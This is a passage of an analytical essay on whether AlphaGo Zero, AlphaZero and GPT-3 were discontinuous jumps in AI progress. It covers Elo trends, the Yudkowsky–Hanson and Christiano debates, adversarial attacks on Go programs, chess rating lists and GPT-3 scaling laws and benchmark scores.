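The largest step in the table is the 1,119 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, both of which learned from human games. Master already had the new network design and training loop, and going from Master to Zero added only 327 points. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed most of the improvement to the new algorithm, but the network design also mattered a great deal. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same set of games, using a residual network (a type from image recognition research) added over 600 points,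 and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

The top of the scale is less certain than the bottom. The team wrote that AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without games against people, so they included the matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They left out Master's 60 wins, so ratings above 3,739 depend almost entirely on DeepMind's programs playing one another. The blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017) put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. With a gap of that size, AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 5,600, which nobody could check by arranging matches.

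### Yudkowsky's claims and Hanson's reply

Within days of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the 2008 debate, and Hanson published a reply.

Yudkowsky's first point was about human knowledge. Over centuries, players have built up an enormous body of Go theory, including joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of this kind was supposed to prevent rapid gains in AI. AlphaGo Zero ignored all of it and played better. (During training it rediscovered several common joseki, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known.)

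Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot in such tools. His claim was that the mass of detail matters more than architecture in broad systems, which engineers build from so many tools that managing the complexity becomes their main problem. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of the simple, general kind, and said he had never supposed that all such tools had already been found.

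Yudkowsky was right about Go, since AlphaGo Zero needed almost none of the field-specific knowledge that Hanson's 2008 position predicted. The reply preserves Hanson's view of general AI by giving up that prediction for single fields. But the results don't show that human knowledge was much of a handicap. Within a day, AlphaGo Zero overtook a network of the same design that only imitated human games, but Master, which started from human games and then improved through self-play, ended up only 327 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero.

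Yudkowsky next claimed that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everybody else, which should not happen in the market of component suppliers that Hanson expected. He suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's skill at using published ideas. One of those ideas was the residual network, which DeepMind took from another part of the field, so Hanson could fairly have cited it as evidence for his own view. Hanson instead argued, as he had about the first AlphaGo, that a lead in one narrow field is little evidence that a single system could outgrow a whole economy. He thought that even a team that found the last simple tool it needed would still lack the complicated combination of everything else.

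Yudkowsky's third claim was about speed. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that, in his view, their developers were losing interest. People had improved and simplified the architecture, and no AI had redesigned itself, so he concluded that gains resembling foom do not require self-improvement. Hanson replied that AI had often made fast progress in narrow domains, but that progress averaged over all domains had been slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

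Yudkowsky expected someone to object that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He pointed out that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. If his opponents now wanted to say that the real world contains facts no AI could absorb quickly, he asked them to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it. The request is reasonable, but the objection is stronger than he allowed. Silver and colleagues wrote that their method applies most directly to games in which two players have opposed interests and can both see everything. The search depends on knowing exactly what position will follow each move, and a program that has to run a company or treat a patient has no simulator that exact.

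Hanson also questioned how much anyone should learn from one success. In the discussion that followed his reply, he compared it to a large terrorist attack. The attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one beforehand was slight evidence that they were becoming rarer, and the two may cancel out. The comparison is sound if powerful new tools are appearing about as often as they used to, but neither man tried to count them. Hanson thought that measuring the complexity of the strongest and broadest existing systems, including the human brain, would provide better evidence.

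### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he seemed to be overestimating AlphaGo's jump. Christiano worked out a figure as they talked, and his revisions roughly doubled it.

He first measured progress in stones, using Grace's rate of one a year, and put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. He estimated that AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger, with one stone due to its larger hardware during play. That was about what the old trend would have produced. But AlphaGo Fan was a prototype still improving quickly, so he thought AlphaGo Zero was a fairer comparison. He put it about eight stones above AlphaGo Fan, which made it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. After subtracting about three stones for computing power, he estimated a lead of six years, or about five if the ratings were inflated.

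Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked how the history of computer chess would look measured in pawns of head start, and whether professional ranks are closer together in Elo as well as in stones. The eight stones surprised him. He would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win. He suspected that somebody had searched the record afterward for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he said Elo was the obvious measure to use.

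Part of this was a misunderstanding. By a "stone" Christiano meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to one stone of head start between amateurs, and Yudkowsky accepted that. Nor had anyone devised the trend line with hindsight, since it dated from before AlphaGo. But Christiano then redid the sum in Elo points, and the answer was much larger. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and the old rate at about 200 points a year:

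3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used during play and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he wrote, without explaining the increase, that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, and he agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. The last column of the table subtracts 400 points for hardware, which is Christiano's two-year adjustment converted to points at his own rate of progress.

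| Old rate (Elo per year) | Years of progress in 3,200 points | Years ahead | Years ahead, less hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| 200 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 230 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 250 | 13 | 8 | 6 |

These rates are easy to defend, except for the highest. One stone a year is 230 points a year on DeepMind's conversion, while the ranks that programs held on the KGS server between 2009 and 2015 suggest a rate between 150 and 190. The estimates fall on both sides of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

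Christiano's starting date also looks wrong. His 3,200 points are almost exactly the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which was stronger than the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gap represents 16 years of progress, but only two years had passed, so AlphaGo Zero was 14 years ahead instead of 11. After the deduction for hardware, the lead is about 12 years at that rate and about 10 at Grace's. His final guess of ten years is therefore reasonable, though the calculation he showed does not quite produce it.

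It is hard to know how much to deduct for inflated ratings. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain in *ELF OpenGo* how ratings become inflated when each version of a program is compared with the one before. The rating rises whenever a new version beats its predecessor, even if it has become worse against older ones. In their own training run, comparing all the versions with each other showed a stretch in which the program got weaker, which the ordinary self-play rating did not show. DeepMind's final ratings came from a tournament among several different programs, which avoids the worst of this problem, but the strongest programs were all closely related. If a quarter of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were inflation, the lead would shrink by nearly two years.

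There are clearer limits on how much of the improvement hardware can explain. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 TPUs, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48, so the gains after AlphaGo Lee did not come from using more hardware during play. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated some 1,100 points above Crazy Stone even without search, when it chose each move by evaluating the board once. That lead equals about five years of progress at the old rate. These comparisons do not account for the computing power DeepMind used in training.

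Accepting a lead of ten years did not change Christiano's view of takeoff. He said that very few people had been trying to improve Go programs, and that such innovations usually start small and become more predictable as an industry grows around them. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI advanced the way this program had, it would happen extremely fast.

### How soon other groups caught up

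A program can be ten years ahead of an old trend without being ten years ahead of its rivals. Christiano once described his lower figure as a five-year lead over the nearest competition, but the lead over other laboratories was much shorter.

Facebook had a superhuman program of the same kind by April 2018, six months after DeepMind's announcement. Tian and colleagues tested the prototype, an early version of ELF OpenGo, against four professionals ranked among the top 30 in the world, and it won all 20 games. The professionals had as much time as they wanted and were paid extra for winning, while the program ran on one GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move. A fuller training run on 2,000 GPUs reached superhuman strength in nine days. The team considered the result arguably comparable to DeepMind's smaller network from the three-day run. DeepMind had released neither its code nor its trained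 networks, so nobody outside the company could test this directly. The comparison does not cover the stronger program from DeepMind's 40-day run.

Groups with less money took longer. Leela Zero, which relied on volunteers' computers, was the strongest open program before Facebook's ELF. In April 2018 it lost to the ELF prototype by 980 games to 18, a gap of about 700 Elo points, though it too later became superhuman. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists PhoenixGo, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. PhoenixGo won a world AI competition in 2018, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019).

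The cost then fell quickly. David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo, which passed ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared the totals:

| Program | Computing used for training |
|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | about 74 GPU-years |
| AlphaZero (Go) | about 41 TPU-years |
| KataGo | about 1.4 GPU-years |

A GPU-year and a TPU-year are different amounts of computing, but the two GPU figures can be compared, and they differ by a factor of about 50.

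So Google's chips were not essential, and rivals without DeepMind's expertise reached superhuman play about half a year after the method was published. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's second claim if it means that a single laboratory can stay ahead for long. But Facebook and the others were following DeepMind's published method. If DeepMind had kept it secret, they would have had to discover it themselves, and these dates don't show how long that would have taken.

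*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* suggests that AlphaGo Zero was easier to reproduce than the original AlphaGo because it needed no human games. On this account, attempts to reproduce the original failed because it was hard to obtain enough expert games. This can be only part of the reason, since the KGS game records that DeepMind used were available online.

KataGo also complicates the argument about human knowledge. It learned from self-play, like AlphaGo Zero, but Wu gave it some Go-specific help. Its input showed which stones an opponent could capture by a well-known tactic, and it had to predict who would own each point of the board at the end as well as who would win. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, a map of ownership shows where the mistake was, which the result alone doesn't. Wu found that such additions still made learning considerably more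 efficient, so knowledge of Go saved a lot of computing time even though superhuman play no longer required it.

### Unusual play

Even in ordinary games, these programs had odd gaps in their ability. One of the first things a beginner learns is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in its training, after it had mastered much subtler things, and Tian and colleagues found that ELF never fully mastered them. ELF's professional opponents gained advantages from such mistakes but could not keep those advantages.

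Later work found a much worse weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply to each move. The training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

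The first version exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early when KataGo was playing without search. The team blocked that trick and trained again. The new version gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo does not detect is in danger until too late, and then captures the whole ring. It won 95.7% of its games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

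The attacking program is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because Elo assumes that players can be ranked in a single order. The attacker's 95.7% score against KataGo implies that it is about 540 points stronger than KataGo. But KataGo is stronger than any professional, professionals are far stronger than these amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rarer as players of a game like Go get stronger.

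Nobody has published such a test on AlphaGo Zero itself. But Wang and colleagues report that another group attacked a private copy of AlphaZero by a similar method and won 65% of games against it while it was searching, so the weakness is probably not unique to KataGo.

The weakness has also been hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions with dangerous rings to its training, and that version never lost to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker made a larger ring and won 56% of its games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The team then trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of its games when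 the defender examined fewer than 65,536 positions per move. Finally, the team replaced the usual type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models, and that program also lost to rings. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

The problem also occurs outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which deals with a computer card game, describes agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

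Christiano's estimate is still fairly sound, because the old trend also came from ordinary games and the older programs had exploitable weaknesses too. Comparisons with people are affected more, because a program's rating predicts its results against people only if they play normally. An expert who knows about the rings can expect to beat KataGo.

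## AlphaZero in chess: a game where progress had been steady

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero. Chess is a useful comparison because people had been writing chess programs since the 1950s. If the jump in Go happened because few people had worked seriously on it, the same method should have produced a smaller jump in chess.

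### The Swedish rating list

The best long-term record of computer chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. From 1984 to 2023, it played programs against each other on standard computers at tournament speed and based its ratings on thousands of games.

| End of year | Leading program | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2,418 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 |
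| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3,221 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3,406 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3,502 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a straight-line trend and finds no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The top rating rose by about 55 points a year over that period. The group took the ratings from Wikipedia and did not verify them.

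The largest departure from the trend came in 2008, when the top rating rose 303 points in a year. The earlier trend was 57 points a year, so the extra 246 points equal 4.3 years of progress. But the association had also introduced a faster computer, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points at the same time, according to Grace's 2013 survey. Without those points, the new program was only about two years ahead of the trend. The top rating then stopped rising, and by 2012 it was back on the pre-2008 trend.

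The list covers only programs that ran on ordinary machines, so it leaves out purpose-built computers such as Deep Blue. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and the top program on the list reached that level in 2004. Deep Blue was about seven years ahead of the programs on the list, though perhaps not ahead of other purpose-built machines, since a weaker version of it had lost to Kasparov in 1996. AlphaZero is also missing, because DeepMind never released it, so placing it on the trend requires using its matches against a program of known strength.

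### A general method in a specialised field

That program was Stockfish, a free, open-source engine that won the leading computer chess championship in 2016. At the time, Stockfish worked much as Deep Blue had. It examined tens of millions of positions a second with alpha-beta search, which abandons a line of play once it is clear that one player would avoid it. It scored positions with a formula that combined hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. It could also look up good opening moves in a book and perfect endgame moves in a table.

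AlphaZero used none of this. It kept AlphaGo Zero's training loop with a few changes, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The network predicted an expected score instead of a chance of winning, because chess has draws. The team no longer rotated or reflected positions, since pawns move only forward. It also updated one network continuously, without testing each new version against the previous best. Almost all the settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go.

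There were reasons to expect this to work worse in chess. The network's design suits games in which neighbouring points matter most, whereas in chess a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had also been much weaker than those that used alpha-beta. But neural networks had been getting better at chess. An early one, NeuroChess, won 13% of its games against a standard program, while Giraffe (2015) played about as well as an international master and DeepChess (2016) as well as a strong grandmaster. Matthew Lai, who wrote Giraffe for a master's thesis, later worked on AlphaZero. The continuous view predicts precursors like these, but none of them came close to beating Stockfish.

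Silver and colleagues suggest that combining a network with Monte Carlo search succeeded because the search averages over many positions, so the network's errors partly cancel out. Alpha-beta search chooses a move based on the single position at the end of the best line, so one badly misjudged position can decide the choice. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it chose them far more selectively.

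### The two matches with Stockfish

In the first match, which DeepMind reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, and turning the Elo formula round gives the gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100 points

At 55 points a year, 100 points is 1.8 years of progress. Since this version of Stockfish was already a year old, AlphaZero was less than a year ahead of the trend. Chess players reacted as if the jump were much bigger. Wesley So, one of the grandmasters Doggers interviewed that week for *AlphaZero Chess*, wondered whether AlphaZero's rating might be 3,700 or even close to 4,000.

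Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers that the result was not very meaningful. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, which wasted the work Stockfish's developers had put into having it choose when to spend more time on a move. Stockfish was also running more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested, with far too little memory to store positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. This confuses the hardware used for training with the hardware used in the match. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of chips, but during the match it ran on a single machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish had 64 processor threads.

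Marco Costalba, another Stockfish developer, accepted some of these criticisms but thought they mattered less than AlphaZero's huge achievement, according to a post quoted in *AlphaZero paper discussion (Mastering Go, Chess, and Shogi)*.

A year later DeepMind reported a longer match in *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes the match conditions, and ChessBase's *Strategy University Vol. 4* gives Stockfish's memory and endgame tables.

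| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44, one for each core |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables for Stockfish | no | yes |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
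| Elo gap | 100 | 52 |

(ChessBase puts the second result at 104 points, but the score gives half of that.)

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games, and the Elo gap fell by almost half. But Stockfish still lost clearly under conditions close to those of the computer championship. AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

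A gap of 52 points is about one year of progress at the old rate. Based on the two matches, AlphaZero was between zero and one year ahead of the trend, compared with about ten years for AlphaGo Zero in Go.

Draws may hide part of the advance. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games, and applying the formula to those games alone would give a gap of about 565 points. The Swedish ratings count a draw as half a point, so the 52-point gap is the right one to compare with their trend. But as draws become more common at the top, the same improvement in play raises a program's rating less. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program, a gap of about 400 points. However, shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, so they may also have had more room to improve than chess programs.

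### Four hours of training and one year of progress

AlphaZero went from random moves to playing better than Stockfish in four hours of training. It was also no more than about a year ahead of the best existing chess program. These facts are compatible, though people often treat them as contradictory. Training time measures how fast a single program learned, not how far it advanced the best available play.

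Romstad called the four-hour training time "highly misleading" because of the hardware DeepMind used. AlphaZero had played about 19 million games against itself by the time it passed Stockfish. DeepMind generated those games on 5,000 TPUs, and a single TPU would have needed over two years. AlphaZero still learned quickly, since even two years is short compared with the decades programmers had spent on chess.

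AlphaZero's learning speed supports Yudkowsky's side. Once DeepMind had a simple general method and enough chips, its program passed through the entire range of human skill and overtook engines built on decades of specialised work in an afternoon, without anyone adding chess knowledge. Christiano's concession about how fast AI research might improve refers to learning of this kind.

People who think AI progress is gradual can cite AlphaZero's small margin over Stockfish. The margin fits Christiano's explanation of the jump in Go, because chess programs had received far more work and a radically different method gained only about a year of progress. Before DeepMind's announcement, anyone could already get superhuman analysis of a chess position free from Stockfish.

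Which of these facts is the better guide to takeoff depends on whether an earlier system will already do much the same work as general AI nearly as well, as Stockfish did for AlphaZero. If so, a fast learner will change little when it arrives; otherwise, what AI can do in the world will advance as quickly as the learner improves in training. Christiano expects such a predecessor, while Yudkowsky thinks generality may arrive all at once.

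Chess results can't settle whether AlphaZero was a discontinuous jump, partly because chess ratings don't measure generality. Silver and colleagues noted that earlier systems built to play many different games were comparatively weak, and *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong. AlphaZero would probably have been a large jump on a measure of how well one method plays several games, but nobody had a trend line for that measure.

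### Felten's argument from the chess trend

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that self-improving AI might not take off at all. His original post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, pointed out that computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for over thirty years while Elo ratings rose in a straight line. Suppose designing better machines is like chess, so that exponentially more intelligence buys only steady gains in design. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I, then after a time T it is only about as large as

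T × log T

which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design works this way, but his background in complexity theory, which studies how results scale with computing resources, made him find it very plausible.

Readers raised two objections to Felten's use of Elo ratings, which he answered a few days later in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). The first was that Elo is already a logarithmic scale. One could exponentiate every rating, so that a 400-point lead became a tenfold ratio, and still make the same predictions about who beats whom. On that scale, a program gaining 50 points a year improves by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Felten replied that Elo is the more natural measure because chess organisations adopted it long before this debate and divide players into classes 200 points wide. This defence is weak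 because their choice shows what is convenient for ranking people, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how much a better machine speeds up the next improvement, which neither scale measures. The second objection was that any numerical measure of chess skill is arbitrary, and Felten agreed that this was arguably correct.

The second objection was that AlphaZero had invalidated the trend. Felten put AlphaZero's rating at perhaps 3,500 and Stockfish's at 3,400, a difference of two years' progress at the old rate, so AlphaZero still fit the linear trend. He also expected the trend to end soon, since no player can be better than perfect. If a player makes one wrong move in every hundred and a game lasts fifty moves, about half of its games will contain no errors. It will at least draw those games against a perfect opponent. That guarantees a score of about 25%, so a perfect player can't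 be rated more than about 200 points higher. Ken Regan, who studies the accuracy of chess play, had estimated that perfect play would rate near 3,600. Felten concluded that ratings would probably flatten within a few years.

Felten based his timing on ratings from different scales. Regan's post *Truth From Zero?* placed perfect play between 3,500 and 3,600 on the championship's scale, where Stockfish stood at 3,226. That left about 300 to 400 points of possible improvement, or six to seven years at the old rate. Regan based this ceiling on the assumption that a slightly randomised version of a current champion program could score 10 to 15% against any strategy.

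### Chess after AlphaZero

Romstad worried in 2017 that training programs like AlphaZero would be too expensive for hobbyists, but thought a large network of volunteers might manage it. Volunteers did train Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's published method. By the time of Stockfish 16, it was Stockfish's challenger in most major tournament finals.

Stockfish's developers instead added a small neural network in 2020 to judge positions, but kept the fast alpha-beta search. Lichess reported that they removed the hand-designed formula altogether in version 16.1. They trained the networks for Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and those for Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions. Hanson expects this kind of borrowing between teams to keep progress steady. Stockfish also supports Yudkowsky's point about knowledge, because it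 now judges positions entirely by what networks have learned, although people still engineer its search.

The change hardly shows in the Swedish ratings. The top rating rose 44 points in 2020, slightly less than in an average year. Christiano noted in 2021 that the real effect might appear only after developers had refined the networks, but the top rating rose just 13 points over the next three years. Felten's forecast of a plateau looks accurate on this measure. However, the same old version of Leela led the list in both 2022 and 2023, so some of the plateau may reflect a lack of newer entries. The association stopped updating the list at the end of 2023, and Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) ends there too.

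Stockfish's own tests suggest that progress continued. The notes for versions 16, 17, 18 and 19 report gains of up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points over the previous major version, or about 185 points between 2022 and 2026, some 40 a year. But adding up tests against each predecessor can inflate a rating, as Tian and colleagues found in Go. The choice of openings also matters, because two nearly perfect players mostly draw from balanced openings, while lopsided ones give the better player more chances to win. The programs are still improving, but by 2026 the gains were barely measurable in ordinary games. In a hobbyist tournament that February, SCCT (2026) rated Stockfish 18 only three points above Stockfish 17, less than the margin of error.

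In the September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of chess strength over time would look like. Yudkowsky expected the slope to jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion, that he couldn't recall anyone describing a break in the chess trend, and that DeepMind had been aiming for generality more than raw strength. Christiano replied by citing the Swedish rating list of chess computers.

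The list cannot test the first part of the guess because it omits Deep Blue, which may well have been a jump over ordinary programs. The second part was wrong, or at least much too strong. Adding AlphaZero to the graph by hand would put it 50 to 100 points above Stockfish 8, and the list's top rating rose by 96 points between 2017 and 2018 with a conventional program on unchanged hardware. Yudkowsky's remark about generality gives fair reason to think DeepMind could have built something stronger, and Romstad thought so too. But Leela's developers spent years optimizing the same method for playing strength, and when the Swedish list closed, Leela was eight points above the best Stockfish version that had topped it.

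## GPT-3, 2020: loss and benchmark scores

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, from February 2019. The largest earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, which had 17 billion.

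GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), had the same design as GPT-2, except that some layers related each token to only some of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. It was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 was therefore almost purely a test of scale, whereas AlphaGo had combined new ideas with more hardware.

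GPT-3 was eight or nine months ahead of the trend in parameter count. The record parameter count had grown elevenfold in the year between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG. At that pace, another tenfold increase would have taken about eleven and a half months, but GPT-3 came three months later. However, parameter count is an input to a model, and the argument about takeoff concerns the capabilities that result.

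### The scaling law

Four months earlier, an OpenAI team that included several of GPT-3's developers had worked out how much a bigger model should help. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on varying amounts of text. Loss fell along a power law in each of three quantities:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

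L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. D is the number of tokens in the training text. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, and one petaflop/s-day is about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula holds only if the other two quantities aren't limiting the model's performance.

The exponents are small, so returns diminish. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The third formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that much compute and 2.22 for a hundredth of it. These losses correspond to perplexities of 5.8 and 9.2.

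Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a compute budget. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. The advice turned out to be poor, and in 2022 a DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with a better balance, using much more text for each parameter. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate that the correction cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

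Nobody could be sure that the curve would continue. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it flattening, but pointed out that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. They had observed the pattern in experiments, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) said it was still unclear why loss follows a power law.

The power law continued to predict loss from compute very accurately. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and plotted loss against compute for these and six tiny models. They extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law," which predicts a 21% fall in loss over that range.

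### Scores against the previous best

At the time, developers usually got high scores on a language test by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that test. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with some examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 (few-shot).

GPT-3 had a zero-shot perplexity of 20.5 on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. GPT-2 held the previous zero-shot record of 35.8. Loss therefore fell from 3.58 to 3.02. The team left out the other common tests of this type because GPT-3's training text contained all or much of their material, whereas Penn Treebank is older than the modern web.

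LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the context of the whole passage. Shortly before GPT-3, doubling the size of the best model had raised the record by only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward." GPT-3 is a little over three doublings larger than Turing-NLG, so at that rate it would have gained about 5 points. It scored 76.2% without examples in the prompt, about 8 points above Turing-NLG's 68.0%, and 86.4% with examples.

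Part of that last increase came from the examples in the prompt rather than from size. They showed that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, which the passage alone doesn't indicate. With these prompts, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters also beat Turing-NLG's record, at less than a sixth of its size. The same prompts lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so a model had to be fairly large to benefit.

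GPT-3's results were much more mixed against fine-tuned systems. These systems set the best earlier scores in the table on every test except LAMBADA.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 85.0 | 90.7 |
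| HellaSwag | choosing a sensible ending | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| SuperGLUE | average of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | detailed factual knowledge | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | finding answers in a text | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| RACE (high school) | English exam questions | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | reading with arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |

(The PIQA score may be inflated, because some of the test material may have been in the training text.)

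On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That beat the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a 2018 model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, but was still 17 points below the record. GPT-3 came close to the best systems on two of the tasks. It was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, and scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

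GPT-3 scored below the best existing systems on most of these tests, so it could not have been a discontinuity in the overall best score on those. But it scored far above the previous best for systems without task-specific training. On CoQA, GPT-2 had scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 4% to 14.6%, and to 29.9% with examples. Jumps of this kind are consistent with Christiano's argument, because hardly anyone had been competing on few-shot scores when fine-tuning gave far better results.

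The comparison with fine-tuned systems also understates GPT-3's ability. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning it for future work, so their table doesn't show how it would have scored if it had been fine-tuned too. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described it as remarkable that GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems on any tests, given how few examples of each task it had seen.

### Barnett's estimate of one or two years

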